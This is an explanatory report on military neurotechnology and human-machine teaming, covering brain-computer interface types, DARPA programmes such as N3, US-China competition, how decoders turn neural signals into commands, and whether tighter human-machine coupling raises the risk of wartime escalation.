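# Military Neurotechnology, Human-Machine Teaming and the Risk of Escalation

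## The technologies and the claim that they raise the risk of escalation

Neurotechnology consists of devices and methods that record, stimulate or connect to the brain and nervous system. Most of it is used in medicine, where it treats Parkinson's disease and lets people with paralysis operate computers. Armed forces also fund it, partly to treat wounded soldiers and partly in the hope of making healthy ones quicker, more alert or able to run several machines at once. Separately, they have paired soldiers with AI systems that sort intelligence, track threats and help to run uncrewed vehicles, and this work is much more advanced. Some researchers in arms control and ethics fear that together the two would speed up military decisions so much that wars would become easier to widen by mistake and harder to contain.

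### Sensing, stimulating and interfacing

*Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sorts the devices by what they do. Sensing devices record the activity of the nervous system. The familiar example is electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Companies already sell EEG headbands for meditation. Stimulation, or neurostimulation, devices deliver electrical, magnetic, ultrasonic or light energy to nerve tissue to change its activity. In deep brain stimulation, for instance, a surgeon places electrodes inside the brain.

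Interfacing means making a working link between the nervous system and a machine, usually through a brain-computer interface (BCI). *Warfare at the speed of thought* (Gielas, 2025) gives the example of a prosthetic arm. When the wearer thinks of a movement, software called a decoder infers the command from the recorded brain signals, and the arm moves. Decoders now usually rely on machine learning. A bidirectional BCI also sends information to the brain, stimulating the area that handles touch so that the wearer can feel how hard the hand is gripping.

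Each kind of device can sit inside the body or outside it. Implanted electrodes give a better signal than an EEG cap, which the user can take off at the end of a shift. But implants normally require surgery, they can move once in place, and if the manufacturer closes down, the patient may find nobody willing to maintain them. A few companies are trying a middle course by threading electrodes through a blood vessel, much as a cardiologist places a stent.

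BCIs can be active or passive. The user of an active BCI issues commands on purpose, for example to steer a drone. A passive BCI monitors the user's attention, stress or fatigue during another task. The worry about escalation mostly concerns active BCIs, while much of the argument against it relies on passive ones.

### People in, on and out of the loop

In human-machine teaming, people and partly autonomous systems share a task and adjust to each other. The machine may only advise, as when a decision-support system ranks, recommends or summarises options for a human who formally decides. The machine may also select and attack targets. The usual terms for autonomy in weapons describe where the human stands relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting.

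A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) gives the example of "fire and forget" weapons, for which the operator chooses the target and the missile needs no guidance after launch. A weapon with a human on the loop selects and engages targets while an operator watches and can halt it. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects and engages targets without further intervention once somebody has activated it. The service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains the Pentagon's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon in these terms.

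These labels describe formal arrangements, which can overstate how much control a person has. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) counts a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini similarly warn that a commander using a decision-support system may keep formal authority over the use of force while time pressure, mental overload and the system's opacity leave little room for the commander's own judgement. Human control therefore has to mean that an operator can actually understand, direct and stop a weapon's use of force.

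A BCI changes how tightly its user is coupled to the machine, but it does not by itself determine which of these positions the user occupies. Someone who flies a drone through a headset may be just as much in the loop as someone with a joystick. Coupling is tighter when less time and fewer steps separate the operator's state from the machine's action.

### What is in the laboratory and what is in use

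Military neurotechnology is at an early stage. UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025*, the summary of an expert conference in Geneva, describes military work on BCIs and related devices as mostly laboratory research, experimentation and limited testing, rather than operational deployment. It calls active non-invasive BCIs "slow, noisy and inaccurate". According to the summary, the first realistic uses are in controlled settings such as rehabilitation, recruitment and training, and if combat units adopt the devices at all, special operations forces will probably do so first.

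The editors' introduction to Gielas's article, on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, goes further than UNIDIR and states that the United States and China are field-testing BCIs. But it identifies no such test, and the article itself deals with research funding, national strategies and civilian implants from companies such as Neuralink. UNIDIR's description is better supported, though it relies on what invited speakers reported and could easily miss secret work.

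AI teaming, by contrast, is in operational use. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026), written for the US National Defense University, reports that machines now analyse the environment and process the data, people interpret and decide, and machines then help to carry out the orders. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, notes that AI-enabled detection already helps early-warning systems to monitor airspace and track threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that weapons with no human in the loop are not yet in widespread development, although US policy does not prohibit them.

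So any evidence from real operations about speed and error has to come from AI teaming. For BCIs there are laboratory results and extrapolation.

### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers important. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation by what the people responsible intended.

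Deliberate escalation is a choice. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War because it hoped to strangle the British war economy.

Inadvertent escalation also starts with a deliberate act, but the side that takes it does not expect the other to see it as escalatory. In late 1950, United Nations forces pushed into North Korea after expelling the North Korean army from the South. Their leaders had discounted the possibility that China would intervene, but it did, and the war went on for two more years. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had provoked China, but later work with Chinese records suggests that crossing the 38th parallel, far to the south, had already done so. A general with only a few days had little chance of identifying a threshold that historians apparently misplaced for decades.

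Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an attack on the wrong target. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. British aircraft raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz, the bombing campaign against British cities.

The London case also shows that the kinds of escalation can overlap, since the accident drew a deliberate reply. They need different remedies because threats can deter an opponent from a step it is contemplating but can't prevent a navigation error. For accidents, the study recommends training, reliable equipment and clear rules of engagement. For inadvertent escalation, it recommends finding out where the other side's thresholds lie and announcing one's own. It also warns that measures meant to deter deliberate escalation may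 make accidents more likely.

### The argument as a chain

Assembled from the works that make parts of it, the claim that tighter coupling raises the risk of escalation runs like this:

1. Armed forces want operators who perceive, decide and act faster.
2. Interfaces and AI shorten the path from perception to action.
3. Human checking along that path shrinks.
4. Errors and misread acts become more frequent, or harder to stop.
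5. The opponent responds under the same pressure, before either side has worked out what happened.

A series of plausible steps can still lead to a doubtful conclusion, because every step has to hold. If each step had an 80% chance of holding and the steps were independent, all of them would hold about one time in three. These numbers are only an illustration, and the steps are not in fact independent.

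The demand for speed is the least disputed step in the argument. Mantellassi and Madziwa trace it to the large volume of data from sensors and connected systems, which someone must analyse and act on ever faster. Some writers have concluded that the human is now the most inefficient element in the system. The demand extends to nuclear forces. HSToday's *Neurowarfare’s Threat to Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* quotes a 2025 statement by US Strategic Command that AI will "enable and accelerate human decision-making" there. This step would fail only if armed forces came to value something else more than speed. Murray and colleagues hint at such a change when they expect command advantage to come less from speeding up individual decisions than from keeping an organisation's understanding current, but their solution still gives the fast work to machines.

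It is less certain that the technology delivers this speed. According to Gielas, a BCI could save milliseconds or even seconds by cutting out the lag between brain activity and physical movement, so that an evasion system starts to respond before the soldier's body does. That saving disappears if the decoder is slower or less reliable than a hand on a control stick, as today's non-invasive devices tend to be. It also matters only where the lag is the main cause of delay. Half a second could help a pilot dodge a missile, but not a headquarters waiting two hours for authorisation to strike. AI is a more plausible way to speed up decisions at that level, because it shortens the long stages of sifting information and drawing up options. However, *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk*, a summary by the German research institute IFSH of an article by Marina Favaro and Elke Schwarz, raises the possibility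 that a future brain interface could shorten a decision on a nuclear strike.

Mantellassi and Madziwa suggest that smoother transfer of information between people and AI could leave less time for human thought and give algorithms more influence. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, would make this worse. But the time saved on analysis could also be used for verification, depending on doctrine and design. Murray and colleagues would have humans supervise most of the cycle and take direct control at the moment of decision. *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* (Afina, 2019) calls for an unconditional override, so that the user can still refuse the response an AI proposes to a missile alert. Either safeguard would interrupt this path to escalation, provided the person has enough time and independent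 information to use it. Without time to consider using the override, the person would be providing only the nominal supervision that Human Rights Watch had in mind.

The next step in the argument, that less checking leads to more error, has some historical support. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, recounts that Cold War early-warning systems falsely indicated nuclear attacks several times, and that people caught the mistakes. These cases show that human checks can matter, but not how often they do. A decoder would add errors of its own, because it has to turn ambiguous neural activity into commands and might react to activity the soldier is unaware of. However, a good enough machine could prevent more mistakes than the lost checks would have caught.

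That reply works for accidents, but much less well for inadvertent escalation, where one side doesn't know the other's thresholds. The UN forces in Korea in 1950 could have had flawless sensors and still crossed China's threshold. *Dangerous Thresholds* argues that people, not weapons, escalate, but adds that any technology that lets a force fight with more speed, range and lethality also lets it cross thresholds faster.

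The most serious historical objection is to the final step. *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, points out that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back. In 1962 American policymakers did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane over Cuba. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers without leading to war between Washington and Tehran. This record is reassuring about the outbreak of war but less so about escalation once a war is under way, as the sequence from the bombing of London to the bombing of Berlin to the Blitz suggests. It also comes from crises in which leaders had time to hesitate. Leaders keep that time if decisions are compressed only for pilots and drone crews, but if the compression spreads to early warning and nuclear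 command, they lose some of the time on which restraint depends, and the old cases become a weaker guide.

Some writers describe a risk of escalation that does not depend on speed. Small Wars Journal (2026) suggests that unequal access to enhancement could itself produce strategic imbalance and escalation, and Mantellassi and Madziwa describe a possible "enhancement race" in which states drop safeguards for fear of falling behind. Both claims concern rivalry between states, so even a perfect override switch would not address them.

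### The opposite hypothesis

The same technologies might make escalation less likely. Tired, overloaded and badly informed people make mistakes, and a passive BCI could in principle detect the overload. Gielas imagines a system that notices one soldier's mental strain and passes the decision to a colleague under less stress. UNIDIR adds that an interface that detects a soldier's subconscious recognition of danger could prompt the soldier to take cover, disengage or call for support sooner, none of which requires firing a weapon. UNIDIR also acknowledges that BCIs might strengthen human control by letting an operator absorb more data and convey intent to a group of drones more quickly.

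The United States may have less than 20 minutes to decide whether to retaliate after detecting a nuclear launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that if AI delivers accurate information sooner, people will have more of that time left for judgement. On this reasoning, machines can speed up part of the process without reducing the time people have to decide.

Kamienski warns in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* that an AI-assisted BCI working in a closed loop with its user may weaken the user's autonomy and pull human reasoning toward the algorithm's. A person who has come to see a situation as the machine does is a poor check on the machine. Better-informed operators might also carry out more strikes. UNIDIR's report recalls the debate over precision-guided munitions, where greater accuracy can encourage more frequent and wider operations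 and so increase the total harm. If operators made half as many mistakes per strike but carried out three times as many strikes, they would make 50% more mistakes in total, and the opponent could misread each one.

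## Defence programmes and what they have delivered

Most of the public evidence on military neurotechnology comes from programmes run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA funds risky research for the Pentagon and leaves others to turn it into equipment. Since the 1970s, the research it funds has produced impressive results with a small number of paralysed or ill people in laboratories and hospitals, but very little of it has reached soldiers.

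### Implants and the patients who tested them

In 1973 Jacques Vidal, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested that electrical signals from the brain could control prostheses or even spaceships. DARPA opened its first neurotechnology programme, "Close-Coupled Man/Machine Systems Research", a year later, according to *DARPA Neurotechnology*, Codon's history of the agency's projects. One product was a silent typewriter, which took its signals from electrodes on the muscles rather than from the brain. Interest then faded until 1999, when DARPA began to fund experiments on monkeys. In one, the monkeys positioned a cursor on a screen without visibly moving. Another showed that a handful of neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, carried enough information to position the cursor.

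DARPA started Revolutionizing Prosthetics in 2005 to try the same thing in people, because many American soldiers were surviving injuries in Iraq and Afghanistan but losing limbs. Jan Scheuermann, who is paralysed from the neck down, used the programme's robotic arm to feed herself a bar of chocolate. McLoughlin and Probasco (2016), writing from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that developed the arm, acknowledge the technology's limits in *Brain-Machine Interfaces*. Moving a natural arm involves hundreds of millions of neurons, but Scheuermann's implant sampled only a few hundred. The brain also tolerates foreign objects poorly, so the implants of the time worked for several years at most. In October 2016, DARPA announced that a second volunteer, Nathan Copeland, could feel touch through a robotic arm that sent signals back to his brain (DARPA, 2016).

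A second line of work dealt with mood and memory. The Scientist's *DARPA Supports Brain Treatment* reported in 2013 that DARPA had promised $70 million over five years for brain stimulation to treat psychiatric illness. According to Defense Media Network, the researchers recruited people with epilepsy or Parkinson's disease who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. That made the experiments ethically much easier, but results from patients may not carry over to healthy soldiers.

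*After Terminator Arm, DARPA Wants Implantable Hard Drive for the Brain* (2015) describes a plan to show patients a series of faces and names, stimulate the area of the brain that forms memories, and look for patterns of stimulation that improve recall. In a later test, patients saw an image, waited briefly, and then had to pick it out from several others. Codon reports that stimulation improved their performance by 37% over baseline, and that researchers eventually tried the device in more than 40 people with epilepsy. This is a good result on a narrow task. The electrodes were temporary and were removed after two weeks, and one company that licensed some of the technology gave up on it after about a year.

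DARPA also paid for better implants. Its Neural Engineering System Design programme aimed to move much more data between brain and computer. Discover's *DARPA Is Spending $65 Million to Meld Mind and Machine* lists the first teams. A group at Columbia University proposed a flexible chip to lie over the visual cortex. Columbia Engineering has since presented a chip from the same group, thin enough to slide between the brain and the skull. It carries 65,536 electrodes and can record from 1,024 of them at once. So far the group has reported long-term recordings in pigs and monkeys.

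*DARPA-funded efforts in the development of novel brain-computer interface technologies* (2015), a review of the agency's work, divides it into projects that restore lost function and projects that improve troops' training and performance. Nearly all the famous demonstrations come from the first group. Codon counts at least 40 programmes in 24 years and more than a billion dollars in grants, and finds that "basically none" of the projects became a widely used technology for soldiers or veterans. Codon admires DARPA, and one of the article's writers works in neurotechnology, so it had little reason to play down the agency's record. Dong Song, who worked on the memory implant, told Codon that DARPA leaves once a technology matures. Companies then find that paralysis is too rare to support a large market.

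### What the volunteers flew

The demonstrations that come closest to a weapon took place in flight simulators. After Scheuermann had practised with the robotic arm for two years, the team replaced it with a simulator. Software converted the wrist movements decoded from her brain into joystick movements. Kryger, Wester and colleagues (2017), in *Flight simulation using a Brain-Computer Interface*, report that the signals came from two arrays of 96 electrodes in her motor cortex. Over six sessions the researchers varied the type of aircraft, the view and the sensitivity of the controls until they found what suited her. By the end, they judged qualitatively that she could perform the manoeuvres they asked for, hold a flight path and avoid dives, spins and crashes.

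Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, described this as Scheuermann flying an F-35 fighter simulator "directly from her neural signaling" (The Washington Times, 2015). Prabhakar added that Scheuermann was thinking about the aeroplane instead of a joystick. That matches Scheuermann's experience, since she began by imagining wrist movements and soon imagined only where the plane should go. According to McLoughlin and Probasco, though, the equipment was still treating her signals as movements of a wrist on a stick. The demonstration showed that a decoder built for an arm could steer something else, but not that a brain implant flies an aircraft faster than a hand does, and steering is only part of a fighter pilot's job.

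Copeland's tests were more ambitious, and DARPA made larger claims for them. In September 2018 Justin Sanchez, who ran the agency's biological research, announced that a user could command three simulated aircraft at once and receive "full sensory" signals back. Defense One's *It's Now Possible To Telepathically Communicate with a Drone Swarm* (2018) likened this to a telepathic conversation with several jets.

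In The Daily Beast's *The Pentagon’s Wild Plan for Mind-Controlled Drones*, DARPA spokesperson Tim Kilbride described the experiment more modestly. He said Copeland steered the lead aircraft up, down and sideways through a series of hoops, and corrected the sideways course of two support aircraft, which had their own hoops. In a separate phase, a volunteer with a similar implant felt directional cues from a single drone and steered left or right in response. Sanchez's announcement had combined the three aircraft and the sensory feedback, but they seem to have come from different tests. Sanchez also said the experiment took place a "handful of months" earlier, whereas Kilbride said the trials had finished in January 2017.

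Something other than Copeland must have been doing part of the flying, though Kilbride did not mention an autopilot. If each aircraft needs a height, a sideways position and a speed, the three together need nine quantities. Copeland controlled four, both directions for the leader and one for each companion, so the simulator must have fixed or managed the other five. This is a sensible way to divide the work, and any real system would probably do the same, but it makes the number of aircraft a poor measure of how much information passed through the implant. Juan Gilbert, who had organised a race between drones steered with EEG headsets, told the Daily Beast that a user could communicate with only one drone at a time, and only in vague commands such as left and right.

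Civilian medicine has since taken up the same idea. In the BrainGate2 clinical trial, a volunteer with a spinal cord injury flew a virtual quadcopter using an implant that decoded the intended movements of several fingers. The researchers chose the task because the volunteer loved flying, according to SpaceWar's *Unprecedented level of control allows person without use of limbs*.

### N3 and the attempt to do without surgery

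Few armed forces would ask healthy soldiers to have brain surgery to steer drones, so in March 2018 DARPA announced the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme (N3) to build two-way interfaces that able-bodied troops could put on for a mission and take off afterwards. In DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019), programme manager Al Emondi predicted that uncrewed systems, AI and cyber operations might make conflicts unfold too fast for people to manage with existing technology. He said a better interface would let commanders "remain meaningfully involved". DARPA thus took the speed of war as given and presented the BCI as a way to keep humans in it.

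DARPA asked for a portable device that could read from and write to 16 independent channels within 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue. That is one channel per cubic millimetre, a space that holds thousands of neurons. The device had to read and write in a total of 50 milliseconds, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*. Several devices together could cover more of the brain.

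An implant in the brain of Ian Burkhart, a paralysed volunteer in Ohio, measured activity at 96 places 30,000 times a second. MIT Technology Review's *The US military is trying to read minds* (2019) uses his case to explain why N3 was so hard. The skull is less than a centimetre thick, but it blurs electricity, light and sound passing through it, and the neurons underneath can be a few thousandths of a millimetre across.

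DARPA chose six teams, which attacked the problem in different ways:

| Team | Reading from the brain | Writing to the brain | Placed in the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battelle | Nanoparticles turn neural signals into magnetic ones | The same particles in reverse | Nanoparticles |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Light guided by ultrasound | Interfering electric fields | Nothing |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Light that detects tiny changes in active tissue | Not part of the project | Nothing |
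| Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) | Not part of the project | Ultrasound combined with magnetic fields | Nothing |
| Rice University | Scattered light | Magnetic fields acting on genetically altered neurons | Genetic material carried by a virus |
| Teledyne | Sensors for weak magnetic fields | Focused ultrasound | Nothing |

DARPA called the Battelle and Rice designs "minutely invasive" because they needed no surgery but put something into the body. The designs do not fit well with Emondi's picture of a headset that soldiers set aside after the mission, because a genetic change to the neurons would presumably remain.

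In the first of three phases, teams had a year to show that they could read from or write to the brain through the skull. They then had 18 months to build working devices and test them on animals, and those still in the programme would go on to human trials. MIT Technology Review put the cost at $104 million, and Codon later put the budget at $125 million or more. In 2019 the Carnegie Mellon team was stimulating a slice of mouse brain in a basement, and its leader, Pulkit Grover, said that nothing like the intended device was yet possible. The Johns Hopkins team could detect a mouse's neurons firing ten milliseconds after it flicked a whisker, but not yet through a skull.

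### Did N3 succeed in secret?

DARPA now lists N3 as complete but gives no results. Battelle won funding for the second phase in December 2020 (Battelle, 2020) and planned to prepare for human trials if DARPA selected it for the third phase. No team is publicly known to have tested a complete two-way headset on people.

DARPA is often silent about its work, so its silence proves little. *The Pentagon's Push to Program Soldiers' Brains* (Defense One, 2018) discusses a book on DARPA by the historian Sharon Weinberger, who found many episodes in which the agency introduced a technology through an appealing use and hid more troubling motives. Researchers with DARPA grants need permission to speak to journalists. But the agency told Codon that its past neurotechnology projects are not classified and that it is too busy to keep its website up to date, so a missing report alone is not enough to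 show a hidden success.

N3's participants have since published work that makes a hidden success less likely. Rice University's *Wireless activation of targeted brain circuits in less than one second* describes a DARPA-funded experiment in which magnetic signals activated chosen neurons in fruit flies. Jacob Robinson, who led Rice's N3 team, said that matching the brain's natural precision would probably take a response within a few hundredths of a second, and that there was "still a ways to go". The Johns Hopkins researchers later showed that small movements of neural tissue may provide a usable signal. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface* presents this as a breakthrough, and it is one, but a new signal is an early step towards a headset. In March 2026 researchers from several of Battelle's partner institutions published *Magnetoelectric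 Nanoparticle‐Based Wireless Brain–Computer Interface* (Zhang, Shotbolt and colleagues), whose subtitle still refers to a "projected technology pathway".

DARPA's plans support the same conclusion. It proposes to spend 36 months on a programme called Firefox, which would use light to detect the movements of neural membranes, much as the Johns Hopkins team set out to do. DARPA says in its description of Firefox that current experimental models have a single sensor channel and produce more data than conventional computers can handle. The N3 requirement was 16 channels in both directions. An agency that already had such a headset would have little reason to fund this research, unless one of its offices were concealing the headset from another. N3 probably advanced several components but fell well short of the device.

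Some newer military work is much less ambitious. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) reports a $1.2 million Air Force project with Neurable that will study whether headphones fitted with electrodes, a form of passive BCI, can track service members' cognitive fitness. The project costs roughly a hundredth as much as N3.

### What RAND expected in 2020

N3 was still in its first phase when RAND published an assessment by Anika Binnendijk, Timothy Marler and Elizabeth Bartels of how the American military might use BCIs. The assessment relied heavily on a tabletop exercise in July 2018, in which military personnel and neuroscientists worked through imagined operations. According to Breaking Defense's summary of the findings, BCIs would probably be useful even in infantry combat, which RAND considered the hardest case, and might speed up command decisions and improve endurance and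 medical care. But they would also give an enemy new ways to jam or hack a force. Soldiers might not trust them, and relations within units might suffer.

The study assumed that human-machine teaming would play a major role in future combat and that BCIs might provide an advantage there, so its favourable conclusion partly reflects those assumptions. An exercise can show how soldiers would use a working interface, but not whether anyone can build one.

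Six years later, AI teaming is in use while military BCIs are still mostly in the laboratory, so the premise about teaming has held up much better than the one about interfaces. RAND reported an estimate by university researchers that troops might control drone swarms with their brains within five to ten years, and five years have already passed. Implants have made real progress, but with patients. Gielas points to Neuralink's first human users in 2024 and to Synchron's implant, which works with consumer products such as Apple's Vision Pro headset.

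RAND also expected BCIs to become more useful as AI and robotics improved. McLoughlin and Probasco had made a similar case in 2016. They argued that people and AI complement each other, but that keyboards and screens limit how much they can communicate. A BCI would let a person tell the machine what to do and leave the details to the AI. However, a machine that handles the details needs fewer instructions, which weakens this argument. An operator who had to steer every drone would gain a lot from a fast link to the brain, but one who only has to tell a self-flying group to search a valley can do it by voice. Better AI could therefore reduce the demand for active BCIs, except where a single order has to arrive within a fraction of a second.

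### Britain, NATO and China

The British and NATO documents are about policy more than devices. In 2021 the UK Ministry of Defence published *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*, written by its doctrine centre with the German armed forces' planning office. It proposes that defence planners think of the person as a platform, like a ship or an aircraft, and it treats brain interfaces as one of the more distant and potentially most powerful forms of augmentation. In April 2024 NATO released a summary of its strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement, which commits the allies to principles of responsible use. Neither document reports a working military BCI. Experiments with European military users tend to concern training. In *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*, Van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2025) tested software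 that used EEG to estimate military student pilots' workload and adjusted the difficulty of a simulated flight to match.

China's public commitments are larger and focus on industry. In 2025 the industry ministry and six other government bodies issued a plan for the BCI industry that calls for technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three globally influential companies by 2030. That October the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan listed BCIs among the industries of the future, alongside quantum technology, nuclear fusion and 6G. Gielas reports that in March 2025 the national healthcare security agency created fee categories for implanting and removing BCIs.

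These measures show that China wants a strong BCI industry. None of them funds a weapon, but China deliberately links civilian and military research, and a good decoder for patients would also interest an army. The measures don't show how far China's armed forces have got with the technology.

### Is there an enhancement race?

Gielas describes "a new kind of arms race", with Israel and Russia joining the United States and China for fear of a strategic disadvantage. This claim is stronger than UNIDIR's warning of a possible "enhancement race". Investment by several countries in the same technology is a race only if at least one of them speeds up, or takes more risks with its soldiers, because of what another is doing.

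The American programmes mostly fail that test. DARPA began its neurotechnology work in 1974, long before there were fears about Chinese implants. Codon attributes the agency's lasting interest to institutional momentum and a few enthusiastic officials, since eight programme managers ran most of its neurotechnology projects over the past quarter-century. Emondi justified N3 by the general pace of future war. N3 took advice from independent legal and ethical experts and worked with federal regulators on the rules for human trials, and it did not visibly drop safeguards.

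Margaret Kosal and Joy Putney offer the most systematic comparison of the United States and China in a 2023 article in *Politics and the Life Sciences*. They built a framework to predict when commercial and military users in each country would adopt BCIs, and concluded that China was likely to do so earlier, even though its national brain project had started later and with less money. This is a forecast about adoption, and it could come true without either country having reacted to the other. But they also warn that the later adopter may lose its say over the rules for using BCIs in war, which gives a government that accepts the warning a reason to hurry.

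American export policy is better evidence of rivalry. In October 2021 the US Commerce Department asked for comments on whether to control exports of BCI technology, and whether it could give the United States or an adversary a military or intelligence advantage. Two months later the department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its research institutes, citing biotechnology for military uses that included "purported brain-control weaponry". When it introduced new controls on emerging technologies in September 2024, they covered quantum computers, advanced chipmaking and 3D printing of metals, but not BCIs. Controls on BCIs would have been hard to limit to military uses, because hospitals use the same electrodes and decoders. The restrictions on the Chinese institutes were a competitive attempt to slow a rival, but they do not speed up the development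 of interfaces for American soldiers.

The rivals seem to be watching civilian progress at least as closely as each other's military programmes. Gielas treats a hospital fee schedule as part of the background to an arms race. If defence ministries read it the same way, two governments could start such a race over devices that neither army has got to work.

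## How a brain signal becomes a machine command

To be worth issuing to soldiers, an interface has to pick a weak signal out of heavy noise and interpret it quickly and accurately enough to outperform a hand-operated switch. Nearly all measurements of this performance come from laboratories and clinical trials, many with paralysed volunteers. The main military exception is a DARPA test, announced in 2012, that combined a camera with an EEG cap.

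### From voltage to command

A man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), who is paralysed and whose speech is very hard to understand, uses one of the best-documented systems. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job with its help. His signals go through six stages that most interfaces share in some form: recording, cleaning, feature extraction, decoding, command and feedback.

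1. Four arrays of 64 electrodes record voltages in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. The hardware samples each electrode 30,000 times a second.
2. Software cleans the recording. It keeps the frequencies at which the firing of nearby neurons shows up, and subtracts noise that the electrodes in an array have in common.
3. The software then reduces the recording to a few useful features. For each electrode it counts how often the voltage crosses a threshold, a sign that a neuron has fired, and measures the power of the signal. The speech decoder receives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds, two for each electrode.
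4. The decoder, a neural network, turns these numbers into probabilities for the 39 sounds of American English, and a language model picks the likeliest words. Another decoder converts imagined hand movements into movements of a cursor.
5. The computer carries out the command by displaying the words or moving the cursor.
6. The man sees the result and can correct it. Sentences that he confirms become training data for the decoder.

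A decoder learns partly from feedback. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, Willsey, Shah and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained the decoder for the BrainGate2 volunteer who flew a virtual quadcopter. He began by trying to move his fingers in time with a hand on a screen, which gave the decoder examples to learn from. Then he took control, and the software refined the decoder by treating every movement away from the target as an error. The decoder still confused his fingers at times. When he pulled down his little finger, the others followed, and the drone went "down and to the left instead of just left".

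A pilot who sees the drone drifting can steer it back, so a mediocre decoder is good enough for a continuous task such as steering. But a command that takes effect all at once, such as releasing a weapon, gives the pilot no chance to correct it halfway.

Signals from an EEG cap go through the same stages but are of poorer quality. The skull blurs them, so no cap can pick out the firing of single neurons. The software instead looks for rhythms and waves that large groups of neurons produce together.

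### Active, reactive and passive interfaces

With an active interface, the user imagines or attempts an action. Imagining a hand movement weakens two of the brain's rhythms, at roughly 8 to 13 and 14 to 30 cycles a second, on the side of the head opposite that hand. A decoder can tell left from right by comparing the two sides. Scalp signals carry much less information about individual fingers, which is one reason EEG drone pilots have been limited to such imprecise commands.

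A reactive interface detects the brain's response to an external stimulus. In a common design, several lights flicker at different frequencies, and activity in the visual cortex matches the frequency of the light the user is attending to. According to Edelman, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, these interfaces have some of the highest information rates of non-surgical interfaces and can distinguish more than 100 options. But the user usually has to look at the chosen light, and an eye-tracking camera can also detect where the user is looking.

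A passive interface takes no commands. Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, imagines how the other two types could control a machine gun on an uncrewed vehicle. In the active version, the soldier identifies a target and imagines pressing a button. In the reactive version, the soldier watches a rapid series of images from the vehicle's surroundings, and the gun fires as soon as the soldier's brain responds to one of them. Both examples are hypothetical, but they show that the type of interface can determine whether a soldier has to decide to fire or only has to notice something for the gun to fire.

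A decoder can often detect a state that the user has never endorsed as a command. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a person may prepare an action and then cancel it, or activate a word that is only one of several candidates. This hardly matters for a passive interface such as a fatigue monitor, which doesn't need the user to agree that they are tired. The designer of an active interface, however, must choose when a signal counts as a command. Triggering early saves time but carries out more actions that the user would have cancelled.

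### The P300 and the search for targets in images

Koecke's reactive design uses a brain response called the P300, a positive wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something rare and relevant to their task. Its most common use is spelling. A grid of letters appears on a screen, the rows and columns flash in random order, and the user concentrates on one letter. That letter is where the row and column that evoke a P300 cross.

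The wave measures only about 10 microvolts, or ten millionths of a volt, according to *Validation of portable, semi-dry electrode-based electroencephalography device*, so other brain activity easily hides it. Researchers therefore repeat the stimulus and average the recordings. Random noise falls with the square root of the number of repetitions, so 16 repetitions cut it to a quarter but take 16 times as long as one.

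An operator can search photographs for targets by watching a rapid stream of them while the decoder looks for a P300. This method, called rapid serial visual presentation, can be much faster than pressing a button for each picture because the operator doesn't have to stop and move. But the brain's response comes 250 to 500 milliseconds after the image, according to Koecke. At ten images a second, two to five more have appeared by then, so the decoder has to work out which image caused the response.

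Neuroscientists disagree about whether the P300 comes before awareness or accompanies it, so Koecke's description of the response as subconscious is open to question. Koecke's claim that it is faster than any computer could manage is also doubtful, because image-recognition software can classify a picture in a few hundredths of a second. The P300 also carries little information about what the person noticed. An operator looking for armed men might produce a P300 on seeing a man with a rifle, a man with a shovel or a dog that ran out unexpectedly.

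### DARPA's threat-warning test

DARPA started the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System in 2008 because sentries were missing so many threats. Its 2012 announcement of the results, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection*, put the miss rate with binoculars, cameras and portable radars at 47% or more. The new system used a 120-megapixel camera on a tripod with a 120-degree field of view. Algorithms picked out anything that might be a threat, including birds and swaying branches. The system then showed these images at about ten a second to a person in an EEG cap, and a computer used the person's brain signals to identify which ones mattered.

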